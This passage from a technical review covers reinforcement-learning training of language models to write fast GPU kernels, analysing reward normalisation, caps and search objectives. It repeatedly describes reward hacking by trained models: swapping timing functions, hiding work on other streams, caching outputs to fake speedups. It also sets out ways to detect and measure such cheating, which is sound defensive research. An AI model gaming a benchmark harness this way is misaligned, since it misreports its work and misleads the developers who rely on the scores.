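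Clipping the advantages after GRPO standardises the rewards limits the cheating program's advantage to 1.5. But the false score has already raised the group's mean, so the honest programs keep their negative advantages. The eight advantages now add up to −1.14 instead of zero, so on balance the update makes the group's programs less likely.

Fixed statistics work better because they turn the clip into an ordinary cap. The upper limit is $1.2 + 1.5 \times 1.0 = 2.7$, and the lower limit is −0.3, which no speedup can reach. Subtracting 1.2 and dividing by a constant don't change the advantages in GRPO, so only the cap affects them. The best honest program now has a positive advantage, as it did with the cap at 3.

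A clip based on group statistics also stops working as an exploit spreads. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the group uses the exploit and gets the same false score, while the other rewards lie close together. The false score then standardises to $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which exceeds $k$ only if

$$f < \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

For $k = 1.5$ this is 31%, so the clip would act on one or two cheats in a group of eight, but not on three.

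### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Once the reward has a fixed upper limit, GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters most in groups whose rewards differ only slightly. In AMDKernelVault, a correct program that is no faster than its reference earns 1.40. If seven programs earn 1.40 and one earns 1.41, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65. The extra 0.01 corresponds to a 12% speedup under the project's formula, which may deserve reinforcement. But a timing error of less than 4% could produce a reward of 1.401, and the advantage would still be 2.65.

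*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that dividing by a small deviation can make updates unstable. Liu and colleagues say this happened when they trained their model for AMD's GPUs. Training collapsed with the usual division, and they solved the problem by subtracting the mean and leaving out the division:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to clustered rewards. Their curriculum groups tasks of similar difficulty, so many programs earn nearly the same reward and the division enlarges the small differences that remain. Elsewhere they say instead that the division shrank advantages to about $10^{-8}$, compared with about 0.5 without it. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because standardised advantages have a root mean square of 1 whenever the rewards differ noticeably, and if the rewards are all equal,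 removing the division doesn't help. They show no training curves for the collapse, so the size of the effect is unknown.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against the division on more general grounds. Each task has its own standard deviation, so dividing by it gives tasks different weights in the training objective. The paper calls this a question-level difficulty bias. With a pass/fail reward and a success rate of $p$, the deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the division multiplies the task's update by

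$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The multiplier is 2 for a task the model solves half the time, 3.3 at a success rate of 10% and 10 at 1%. It rises equally for very easy tasks. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with this weighting and large groups, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the tasks, while the version without division maximises the average of $p$. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every task, but they distribute training effort differently before that point.

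The weights vary less in small groups. A group of eight with both successes and failures has between one and seven successes, so the weight, one over the standard deviation, lies between 2 and 3.02. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports average weights of 2.84 for its hardest prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%. The number of usable groups varied much more. Because groups with equal rewards have no effect, the hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for the easy ones.

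These figures come from pass/fail rewards and understate the risk for speed rewards, which can differ by any amount. In the group with seven rewards of 1.40 and one of 1.41, 1 divided by the standard deviation is 302, which is a hundred times the largest value possible with pass/fail rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) directly compares training with and without the division, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to express how sure it is of its answers. Removing the division raised the results by 0.06 on average across tasks. That supports removal, but expressing uncertainty has little in common with writing kernels, and the rewards don't come from a timer.

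*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses a separate bias, which arises because groups whose rewards are all equal drop out of training. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, any remaining group of eight attempts has at least one success, so its mean reward is at least 0.125. A success then appears less exceptional than it is. The paper proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it.

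### Leave-one-out baselines

*DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the one at AMD, subtracts the mean of the other programs' rewards from each program's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its reward is 1 for correctness plus the speedup, which is capped at 3, and the final version adds the profiling term.

They object that the ordinary mean includes the program's own reward. Subtracting a baseline from a reward leaves the average update unchanged only if the baseline doesn't depend on the program in question. For such a baseline $b$, the expected contribution is zero because the probabilities of all possible programs always add up to 1:

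$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

In a group of $N$ programs, however, the mean contains $1/N$ of the program's own reward. Subtracting it removes the same fraction of the learning signal, so the average update is $1 - 1/N$ times what it should be. The leave-one-out advantage avoids this:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)\right)$$

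The right-hand side shows that leaving one out multiplies every advantage in the group by the same number, so the signs and relative weights stay the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue correctly that this gives rare successes a stronger signal, but it also scales up the advantage of any cheat. In the eight-program group without a cap, the cheat's advantage rises from 15.06 to 17.21, and the best honest program's falls from −1.64 to −1.87.

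The correction matters more when groups differ in size. Dr. Kernel revises each program over three rounds, and some attempts end early, so later rounds can have fewer valid programs. The ordinary mean shrinks the signal by 6% in a group of 16 but by half in a group of two, and leave-one-out removes this difference.

In their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the leave-one-out run produced a larger share of kernels that were both correct and faster than PyTorch in every round than the GRPO run, which stopped improving after about 200 steps. It isn't clear whether the GRPO run also divided by the standard deviation. If it did, the experiment tested two changes at once. Otherwise, the two methods differed by only 7% in full groups of 16, and most of the gap would have to come from smaller groups or from chance.

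Subtracting a mean can make training less stable when most programs fail. In CUDA-L1's second stage, where the model trained on its own working programs, Li and colleagues gave successes a reward of 1 and failures 0, and subtracted nothing. They found this more stable than using a baseline, which they guessed would have produced negative updates for the many failed programs.

### Tasks with more room for improvement

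One clear benefit of the division is that it puts all tasks on the same scale. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) sampled 64 kernels for each of five KernelBench tasks from a 120-billion-parameter model. The fastest correct kernels for each task had speedups of 859.8, 191.7, 23.8, 15.6 and 13.6. Barnes attributes these differences to how much each task can be improved. Some of the largest speedup may be false, since the timing uses the same kind of GPU markers that failed to time work on hidden streams in CUDA-L1. A false speedup would affect training in the same way as a real one.

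The table shows the advantage of the best program in a group of eight when the other seven match the reference exactly.

| Best speedup in the group | Mean subtracted | Cap at 3, then mean subtracted | Divided by the group's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 859.8 | 751 | 1.75 | 2.65 |
| 13.6 | 11.0 | 1.75 | 2.65 |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.65 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.65 |

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the deviation gives the first task more than 4,000 times as much weight in a shared update as the task with a 20% gain. Dividing by the deviation gives every task the same weight, including the one whose 1% gain may be noise. With a cap and no division, the largest gains count ten times as much as a 20% gain, and the 1% gain hardly counts. Any project that removes the division should therefore limit the speed reward first, as Liu and colleagues and Liu, Xu and colleagues do.

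Rewards can still differ widely in size when speed is measured relative to each task's baseline. Barnes trained the model on this kind of speedup and calls the rewards normalised, but the five figures above are also ratios to a baseline, and they differ by a factor of 63.

### Where the mean and deviation come from

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind faced a similar problem of scale in 2013, when they used one deep reinforcement learning algorithm with the same settings for several Atari games whose scores differ greatly in size. They replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1. This put the games' rewards on the same scale, but the rewards no longer distinguished large gains in score from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost worth hundreds of points earned the same reward as eating a pellet worth 10.

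In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues proposed an alternative called Pop-Art. It normalises the values a network must predict, using running estimates of their mean and spread. Whenever the estimates change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same in the original units. GRPO has no network that predicts rewards, so only the running estimates are relevant to it.

For a speed reward, a running mean and deviation for each task would give each task its own limit and wouldn't depend on a single group, but each task would have to come up often. Kevin's final run had 40 steps with eight tasks each, or 320 groups for 180 training tasks. Each task appeared less than twice on average, which is too few for a reliable running estimate.

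Estimates of the mean and standard deviation across all tasks have plenty of data, but they shift as the model changes. Suppose rewards for legitimate solutions have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0, so clipping at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean starts at a speedup of 2.7. If an exploit that always scores 18 then appears, the estimates gradually include its scores.

| Share of programs using the exploit | Running mean | Running deviation | Speedup at which the clip begins |
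|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 1.37 | 1.95 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 2.88 | 5.13 | 10.6 |
| 30% | 6.24 | 7.74 | 17.9 |

As the exploit becomes more common, its high scores raise the clipping limit. Once 30% of programs use it, clipping removes almost nothing from a score of 18. Fu and colleagues saw a related failure in their chat model, where clipping around a running mean led to a win rate of zero. If developers set the limit before training, based on programs they have inspected, the exploit can't raise it.

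Outliers affect the median less than the mean. The median absolute deviation (MAD), a common measure of spread, is the median distance of the values from their median. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. In the eight-program group, the median reward is 1.05 and the scaled MAD is 0.30, whereas the mean is 2.94 and the standard deviation is 5.71. The false score has little effect on the median or the MAD.

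However, dividing by the MAD removes the limit of $\sqrt{G-1}$, and the cheat's normalised reward is 57, so a clip is essential. With a clip at 1.5 and GRPO's standardising afterwards, the cheat has an advantage of +1.58 and the best honest program has +0.93. This is much better than smoothing with the group's mean and standard deviation, which gave +2.62 and −0.23. The clip remains effective after the second standardising because the honest programs are now spread over much of the range between the clip's limits.

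The MAD is unusable when more than half of the group has the same reward, because it is then zero. This would happen on a hard task where five of eight programs fail. An implementation needs to set a minimum value for the MAD or calculate it from correct programs only. The median protects against exploits only while a minority of programs use them. If five of eight programs use the same exploit, the median is the exploit's score, and the legitimate programs become the outliers.

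None of these kernel projects compares group, running and median-based statistics in training. The calculations show how each would change the weights in one update, but not how much each would speed up the resulting programs or reduce reward hacking.

### Scores that return as examples

In CUDA-L1, scores also influence the model through the two scored examples in each prompt, and clipping advantages doesn't change that influence. Such examples can change a model's output even if its weights stay fixed. Li and colleagues tested existing models without further training, putting up to four earlier programs in the prompt. The number of tasks that DeepSeek-R1 sped up by more than 1% rose from 18 to 162 out of 250. Repeated attempts probably explain part of this increase.

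The choice of examples also made a difference during training, as the table shows.

| Training after the first two stages | Mean speedup | Tasks with a gain over 1% |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without examples | 2.41 | 207 |
| Examples chosen at random | 2.14 | 186 |
| Examples chosen by score | 3.12 | 226 |

Random examples gave worse results than no examples, so favouring high scores seems useful, but the danger is favouring them too strongly. The mean that Li and colleagues subtract in their selection formula cancels out, so it doesn't reduce the dominance of large scores, but other changes would. The next table compares how much more likely the first draw is to choose a bucket with a score of 18 than one with a score of 2. The last row assumes six buckets with average scores of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 18.

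| Selection rule | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Raw score, temperature 1 | 8.9 million |
| Raw score, temperature 10 | 5 |
| Natural log of the score, temperature 1 | 9 |
| Score capped at 3, temperature 1 | 2.7 |
| Score divided by the buckets' standard deviation, temperature 1 | 14 |

A higher temperature reduces the ratio but makes selection among ordinary scores nearly random. At a temperature of 10, a bucket with a score of 3 is only 11% more likely to be selected than one with a score of 2. A cap keeps the preference for 3 over 2 but removes the extra preference for 18.

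The speedup shown in the prompt needs the same cap as the score. If the database selects examples by their capped scores but the prompt still shows a speedup of 18, the exploit will appear far better than the other example.

### A recommended order of operations

The order below follows from these calculations and from the failures that the projects report. None of the projects has tested the full sequence.

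1. **Check the program.** Test its correctness and look for known cheats before using its speed. A rejected program then gets the reward for failure, and its false speed never enters a mean or the example database.

2. **Repeat the timing and take a median.** Do this while the numbers are still speedups. After normalising, a 1% timing error and a 1% gain can have the same large advantage.

3. **Limit the speedup.** Use a fixed cap or a logarithm with fixed limits, and state the limits in units of speedup. This must happen before any step that combines scores, since one false score can shift the mean for the whole group.

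4. **Add the credit for correctness, then combine the rounds.** In the earlier example based on Kevin, a false score of 18.3 in the last round raised the third round's reward to 8.6. A cap of 3 on each speedup would have lowered that to 2.6. Capping the four totals at 3 instead would have made them all equal, so the comparison between rounds would have disappeared.

5. **Subtract the mean of the group.** Use the leave-one-out mean if the number of valid programs varies. With the speedup already capped, one false score can raise this mean only slightly.

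6. **Choose the scale.** The simplest choice is not to divide, because the cap already limits the differences between tasks. A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. With a minimum of 0.1, a single reward 0.01 above seven equal ones has an advantage of 0.09, and one 0.2 above them has an advantage of 1.75.

7. **Clip the advantages last, if at all.** Standardising again after a clip can restore most of what the clip removed. A clip at this point can limit a program's weight, but it can't correct a mean that a false score has already distorted.

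8. **Store the limited score with the program.** Use it both to select examples and to describe them in the prompt. If an exploit comes to light later, remove its programs from the database, since new advantages won't erase the old examples.

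## Training for the single best program

A cap on the speed reward is a poor choice when the goal is a single record-fast kernel. With a cap at 4, a real 4-fold speedup earns as much as a real 64-fold one, so training does not reward the further gains needed to set a record.

Average reward is also the wrong target when the user keeps only the fastest program. Suppose one policy always writes kernels with a speedup of 2, while another writes kernels with a speedup of 1 with probability 0.9 and 6 with probability 0.1. Their averages are 2 and 1.5, so ordinary training favours the first policy. But 20 samples from the second have an 88% chance of including a kernel with a speedup of 6.

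In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) base a training method, TTT-Discover, on this argument. The method continues to train a language model on the one problem the user wants to solve, then returns the program with the highest reward from the whole run. The model has no use after the run, so its average performance doesn't matter.

They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained a small set of added weights for 50 steps. Each step produces 512 programs in eight groups of 64, and the programs in a group are all attempts to improve the same earlier program. A run costs about \$500. For kernels, a working program's reward is proportional to one over its running time, and therefore to its speedup. A program that fails gets zero.

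### The entropic objective

TTT-Discover replaces the average reward with an entropic objective:

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward of a sampled program, and $\beta$ controls how much high rewards count. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the objective approaches the average reward, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the maximum. At $\beta = 1$ the steady policy above scores 2 and the erratic one 3.76, so the preference has already reversed. (Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave out the factor $1/\beta$, which for a given group changes the size of the update but not its direction.)

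In a group of $N$ programs, each one receives a share of the weight:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}$$

A fixed $\beta$ is hard to choose. At $\beta = 2$, a program whose reward is 0.01 higher than the rest gets 2% more weight than each of them, while one whose reward is 17 higher gets practically all the weight. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large $\beta$ can make early training unstable, and that a small one leaves almost no signal later, when improvements are small.

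They therefore choose $\beta$ separately for each group, so that the weights differ from equal weights by a fixed KL divergence:

$$\sum_i q_i \ln(N q_i) = \ln 2$$

Putting equal weight on half of the group and none on the rest would give the same divergence. The left side grows with $\beta$, so bisection finds the right value.

With eight programs, seven of which have equal rewards, let the best one have share $p$ and each of the others $(1-p)/7$. The equation then holds at $p \approx 0.63$. The reward values don't appear in this calculation, so the share is the same no matter how much higher the best program's reward is.

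| Lead of the best program | $\beta$ | Share of the best program | Share of each other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 247 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.47 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 63 | 0.039 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

The method strongly favours the top sample regardless of the size of its lead, so a 64-fold speedup gets no more weight than a 4-fold speedup would in the same position. It also doesn't exclude any speedup for being too high.

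GRPO also ignores the size of the lead when the other seven rewards are equal. The two methods differ when rewards are spread out. TTT-Discover computes each advantage by comparing a program with the average of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i} e^{\beta r_j}} - 1$$

The table applies this to the earlier group of two failures, five honest programs and an eighth program whose true speed equals the reference's. The table leaves out TTT-Discover's KL penalty.

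| Program | GRPO, correct timing | TTT-Discover, correct timing | TTT-Discover, false 18 | TTT-Discover, false 18 capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each failure | −1.68 | −1.00 | −0.65 | −0.86 |
| Honest, 0.9 | +0.18 | −0.79 | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Honest, 1.3 | +1.01 | +5.73 | −0.57 | −0.33 |
| Eighth program | +0.39 | −0.56 | +10.75 | +9.89 |

When the timing is correct, GRPO mostly pushes the model away from programs that fail, while TTT-Discover pushes it towards the fastest program and away from most of the other working ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the fixed divergence stops a few outliers from dominating the update. It limits their share, but in this group the false score still gets most of the weight, and every program with a genuine score gets a negative advantage.

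A cap also protects much less under TTT-Discover than under GRPO. Capping the false score at 3 gave the best honest program a positive advantage under GRPO, but that program's advantage stays negative under TTT-Discover, which sets a larger $\beta$ and so restores most of the cheating program's lead. In the groups of 64 that TTT-Discover uses, a single leading program gets 31% of the weight and an advantage of 27.8, compared with a maximum of 7.94 under GRPO.

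### Results on GPU kernels

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method on past competitions run by GPU MODE, a community of kernel developers. One task was TriMul, a triangular matrix multiplication from the protein-structure system AlphaFold. The researchers timed programs only on an H100 during training, but the resulting kernels also beat the best human entries on three other GPUs.

| GPU | Best human (µs) | TTT-Discover (µs) | Reduction in time |
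|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,371 | 1,161 | 15% |
| A100 | 4,532 | 2,198 | 51% |
| B200 | 1,039 | 914 | 12% |
| MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 | 38% |

The other task was part of DeepSeek's attention mechanism, on AMD's MI300X. On this task, the method didn't beat the best human kernel by a statistically significant margin on any of three machines. During training, the programs were timed on Nvidia's H200 because MI300X processors weren't available in large numbers.

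Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested their method on TriMul with parts removed, keeping the number of samples the same. They measured these times with their own H100 harness. "Archive" means that new programs start from promising earlier ones.

| Training objective | Starting point | Best time (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, $\beta$ chosen per group | Archive | 1,203 |
| Entropic, $\beta = 2$ | Archive | 1,484 |
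| Average reward | Archive | 1,986 |
| No training | Archive | 2,061 |
| Entropic, $\beta$ chosen per group | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |

Reusing earlier programs made the largest difference. Without it, training hardly improved on drawing 25,600 independent samples and keeping the best. That fits an experiment by Barnes on KernelBench, in which sampling alone beat one to five GRPO steps with the same amount of compute. With reuse, training on the entropic objective gave a best time 39% lower than training on the average reward. This is good evidence for aiming at the maximum reward, though it comes from one task and apparently one run per version. Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept that more tuning might improve the weaker versions, and they didn't test a capped reward.

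The researchers checked the winning kernels thoroughly. The training harness used the competition's code to test correctness and measure speed. For the H100, the researchers took the 20 kernels with the best training scores, timed each three more times and submitted the one with the lowest average. The official leaderboard timed the H100 and A100 entries. A server problem prevented submission for the other two GPUs, so the researchers ran ten trials on a copy of the official setup, which the organisers confirmed.

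Three GPU MODE organisers also reviewed the solution. They attributed the gain to fused operations, which reduce memory traffic, and judged the solution similar to the best human approach but better executed. They also warned that its 16-bit intermediate values, which the competition's tolerances allow, could cause numerical problems in full workloads.

### One missed exploit can win

An exploit that appears once among thousands of programs has little effect on the average score, but a search for the single best program will return it if it scores highest. If each sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using an exploit, 25,600 samples have a 92% chance of producing at least one.

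The archive makes this worse because it stores raw rewards. TTT-Discover scores each possible starting program $s$ by

$$Q(s) + c\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

where $Q(s)$ is the best reward of any program written directly from $s$, or the reward of $s$ itself if it is untried. $P(s)$ favours high-ranking programs, $T$ counts all the expansions so far, and $n(s)$ counts those of $s$ and its descendants. The constant $c$ is 1. In an archive of 1,000 programs after 200 expansions, an untried honest program with a speedup of 1.3 would score about 1.8, even though the false score widens the range of rewards. An untried exploit measured at 18 would score about 18.5. A rule against using a program and its descendants in the same step slows the takeover, but the exploit's line keeps its place at the front.

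Searches for fast kernels produce many exploits. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its checks rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5% of the total. Of these, 134 replaced a timing function with one that reported a shorter time. If 14.5% of 25,600 samples were exploits and the checks missed 1% of those, about 37 would get through, and any of them could be selected as the best program.

The most common violation there, found in 259 submissions, was computing in lower precision and converting the result back. TriMul's rules allowed much the same technique. Whether it counts as cheating depends on the precision the task specifies, so the organiser should decide this before the search begins.

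GPU MODE's own harness also had faults. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes exploits that got past it, including timer manipulation and others that produced physically impossible scores. Its authors include the three organisers who reviewed the TriMul solution. These faults don't prove that the TriMul solution used an exploit, but they meant that passing the harness wasn't enough to rule one out.

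The blog post *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes a submission to another GPU MODE contest that cached its result, so the computation did not run during timing. The submission briefly ranked at 1.203 milliseconds, while the fastest version without caching that the author validated took 29.932 milliseconds. A search that kept only the fastest program would have discarded all the honest submissions in favour of the cached one, which appeared about 25 times faster.

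### Rewarding unfamiliar approaches

In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (May 2026), Riaz, Umer and colleagues proposed a change to keep TTT-Discover from settling on one approach too early. They train five sets of added weights on the same base model and measure how much their predictions for each next token differ. Larger differences suggest that the model hasn't yet learned that region of the search space, so programs that produce them get a bonus. An extra training term keeps the five sets different, because without it the differences in their predictions almost vanished within two passes.

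The method standardises the bonus within each group, clips it at three standard deviations and adds it to the ordinary advantage. The clip has no effect in the paper's groups of eight, because no standardised value can reach 3 in a group that small. The method sets $\beta$ from the measured rewards alone, so it does not reduce the weight of a false score.

They tested it on four mathematical problems with an 8-billion-parameter model and one random seed. The best reward rose slightly on three and fell slightly on the fourth, and the solutions stayed more varied on all four. They didn't test kernels, where timing measurements can go wrong in ways that a formula for checking a mathematical construction can't.

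With a speed reward, the bonus for unfamiliar programs could increase cheating, because an exploit may be just such a program. Riaz and colleagues warn that their method would actively search for loopholes in a loosely specified checker, and they advise auditing the checker before using more compute.

### Summing later scores or taking the best

Kevin's designers faced a related choice when they gave each round of an attempt credit for later rounds. Baronio and colleagues compared two ways to calculate a round's reward, where $r_i$ is the score in round $i$ and $\gamma$ is the discount:

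$$R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_t = \max_{i \ge t}\, \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

Rewarding the sum of scores encourages several good kernels, while rewarding the maximum encourages one very fast kernel. The researchers tried each with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.8, and gave the trained models 16 attempts of up to eight rounds. The sum with 0.4 scored lower in the first round but scaled best over eight rounds. The maximum with 0.8 did better with fewer rounds.

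The discount also determines how far a false score spreads. In the earlier example, three honest kernels scored 1.3 each, and a cheat in the fourth round scored 18.3.

| Calculation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 18.3 |
| Maximum, 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 18.3 |
| Sum, 0.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Maximum, 0.8 | 9.4 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 18.3 |

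With a discount of 0.4, taking the maximum limits how much credit for an exploit spreads to earlier kernels better than summing does. At 0.8, both methods give the first kernel much of the credit for an exploit three rounds later.

This comparison doesn't show whether it is better to train for the average or the best program, because Kevin's training averages over attempts even when it takes the maximum over rounds. TTT-Discover instead gives most of the weight to the best samples.

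### Choosing between the average and the maximum

Bounded rewards are safer for a reusable model trained on many tasks with an imperfect harness, because nobody can read all the programs and the finished model keeps any exploit it has learned. The user can still look for the fastest program after training by sampling many and keeping the best. Kevin's average speedup per attempt was 0.40, counting failures as zero, but the best of 16 attempts averaged 1.10.

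The maximum reward is the better target when there is only one problem and a person will inspect the winning program. The user needs to read perhaps 20 kernels rather than 25,600, and discards the model afterwards. If the winner is an exploit, the user can fix the harness and rerun the search.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring output and comparing its speed with the hardware's theoretical limits. In the diagonal-matrix task, for example, reading one matrix of 32-bit numbers and writing another moves about 134 megabytes. A GPU that moves 2 terabytes per second to and from memory takes at least 67 microseconds to do this, so a much shorter time is suspicious. Testing the kernel in real use is another safeguard. In *SpecBench* (2026), the search optimises a public score, while a private test runs the kernel in complete training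 workloads and measures their throughput.

A search can also combine the two approaches by keeping a raw score and a bounded score for each program. It uses the raw score to rank programs for human inspection, and the bounded score to set training weights and choose starting programs. An unchecked exploit can then reach the top of the inspection list without dominating the search.

With TTT-Discover's objective, the cap must be low enough for legitimate programs to reach it. If a program that cheats is alone at the cap in a group of eight, it gets about 0.6 of the weight, but if two legitimate programs tie with it, each of the three gets 0.31. One option is to set the cap at the fastest speed that a person has verified and raise it after each new verified record. None of these projects has tested a moving cap, and it would slow the search whenever a real record had to wait for inspection.

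If more than half of the group ties for the highest reward, no value of $\beta$ reaches a divergence of $\ln 2$. The search for $\beta$ then runs to its upper limit, and the tied programs get all the weight. An implementation that caps rewards should handle this case explicitly.

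## Testing whether a reward change reduced cheating

A cap on the reward lowers its average even if the model's programs stay the same, so a falling reward doesn't show that cheating fell. Suppose 80 of 100 programs are legitimate with a speedup of 1.2, and the other 20 use an exploit that scores 18. The mean reward is 4.56, and a cap at 3 lowers it to 1.56 for the same programs. If cheating then doubled to 40 programs, the mean under the cap would be 1.92, less than half of the original. To find out whether the cap reduced cheating, developers have to count the programs that cheat and compare training runs that differ only in the reward.

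### A four-arm experiment

Developers can separate the effect of a bounded reward from that of better checks by training four versions of the same model. The first is rewarded for raw speedup, the second for bounded speedup, the third for raw speedup with stricter checks, and the fourth for bounded speedup with stricter checks. Any repair to the timer counts as a stricter check. Developers train all four on the same tasks with the same number of sampled programs, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

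The table gives invented results, as the share of programs that cheat.

| Reward | Original checks | Stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | 33% | 6% |
| Bounded speedup | 20% | 5% |

Here the cap reduces cheating by 13 percentage points under the original checks but by only 1 point under the stricter ones. A team that made both changes at once would see cheating fall from 33% to 5% and couldn't tell that the stricter checks alone would have produced nearly all of that drop.

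The starting model also affects what a test can show. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind CUDA-L1, began their runs from saved models that already cheated in about a quarter of their answers. This ensures there is cheating to reduce, but it tests only whether a method suppresses an established exploit, not whether it prevents a new one. A cap could do well at one and badly at the other. The researchers also fixed the versions to compare, the main measure and the decision rule before the runs started, and used the same seeds for the compared runs so that the problems at each step were the same.

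### Measuring cheating and speed

The checker that counts exploits should not be used in training. If it were, the versions trained with stricter checks would do well partly because they had learned to satisfy that checker. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) follows this rule for competitive programming problems, using a test procedure with a known leak for the training reward and a strict one only for auditing.

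The checker should also examine every program, or a random sample, regardless of score. In CUDA-L1, a sharp rise in reward triggers the review. A capped reward rises sharply less often, so a checker triggered this way would find fewer exploits even if the model cheated just as much.

An imperfect checker makes differences look smaller. Suppose it catches 60% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest programs. If the true cheating rates are 32.8% and 20%, it flags 23% and 16%, and a gap of 12.8 points shrinks to 7. Developers can correct for this if they know both error rates:

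$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

The correction assumes that error rates are the same in all four versions. People can test this by reading a random sample from each version without knowing which version it came from.

Counting cheats by type is more informative than counting only the total. In *SOL-ExecBench*, the rejected submissions included 100 that hid work on other streams and 67 that returned cached outputs. A cap on the reward removes much of the extra reward for hiding work on another stream but none for copying the reference, which has a speedup of 1, so the total might stay the same while the mix changes. The size of false gains also needs to be measured separately from their frequency. *SpecBench* found gains in the public score without real gains in 84.0% of its kernel evaluations for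 Claude Opus 4.5 and 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, but GPT-5.1-Codex had the largest average gap between the public score and the one measuring real gains.

Developers need to measure speed with a second harness that has its own timing code, on tasks that the model never trained on. The median speedup of the honest programs is a good summary, but it can mislead when a model cheats on every hard task. The model's honest programs then come only from easy tasks, and their median may look better than that of a model that attempted every task honestly. Developers can avoid this by comparing only tasks that all four versions solved honestly. They can also report the share of all attempts that are both honest and faster than the reference, counting cheats as failures, as Liu, Xu and colleagues do in *Dr. Kernel*.

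### How many programs and how many runs

Suppose the raw reward leads to cheating in 82 of 250 programs, the 32.8% that Li and colleagues counted in CUDA-L1, and a bounded reward leads to 50 of 250, or 20%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.328 \times 0.672}{250} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{250}} \approx 0.039$$

The 12.8-point fall is therefore about 3.3 standard errors. A fall that large would rarely happen by chance if the only randomness came from which programs the models wrote.

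Training runs also vary. If the true cheating rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, and each reward has one run, the standard error rises to 14.7 points and the same fall is only 0.9 standard errors. Sampling more programs would hardly help, since even an unlimited number from the same two runs would leave a standard error of 14.1 points. With six runs per reward, the fall would be about 2.1 standard errors.

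Within a run, an exploit often either takes over or stays rare, so it is more informative to count the runs in which it took over. If all three runs with the raw reward end in cheating and none of the three with the bounded reward do, chance alone would still produce a split this extreme 10% of the time. With four runs of each, the probability is 3%.

### What CUDA-L1 shows about smoothing

Li and colleagues repaired the fault in the timer, then introduced reward smoothing together with a checking model and a database of known exploits. Their table of components compares the training stages, GRPO without examples in the prompt, and three ways to choose those examples, but it has no row for a system without smoothing or for one without the checking model. They report a count of exploits only for an early version, not for the finished system. Repairing the timer would by itself have removed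 the reward for hidden streams, so the results don't show whether smoothing reduced cheating.

The final evaluation isn't independent either. It used a procedure similar to the one in training, with 20 minutes of timing per task instead of 30, so a fault that survived training could raise the final scores too. According to Dai and colleagues, Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same KernelBench tasks, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Dai and colleagues removed any training task whose code had a structural similarity above 0.9 to a KernelBench task.

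This objection matters less to someone who only wants fast code for those 250 tasks. But Li and colleagues also claim that the model's skill extends to unseen kernels, and their transfer tests ran the finished programs on other GPUs rather than giving the model new tasks.

Their figures also show why a single average can mislead. The middle column below removes only the fastest program.

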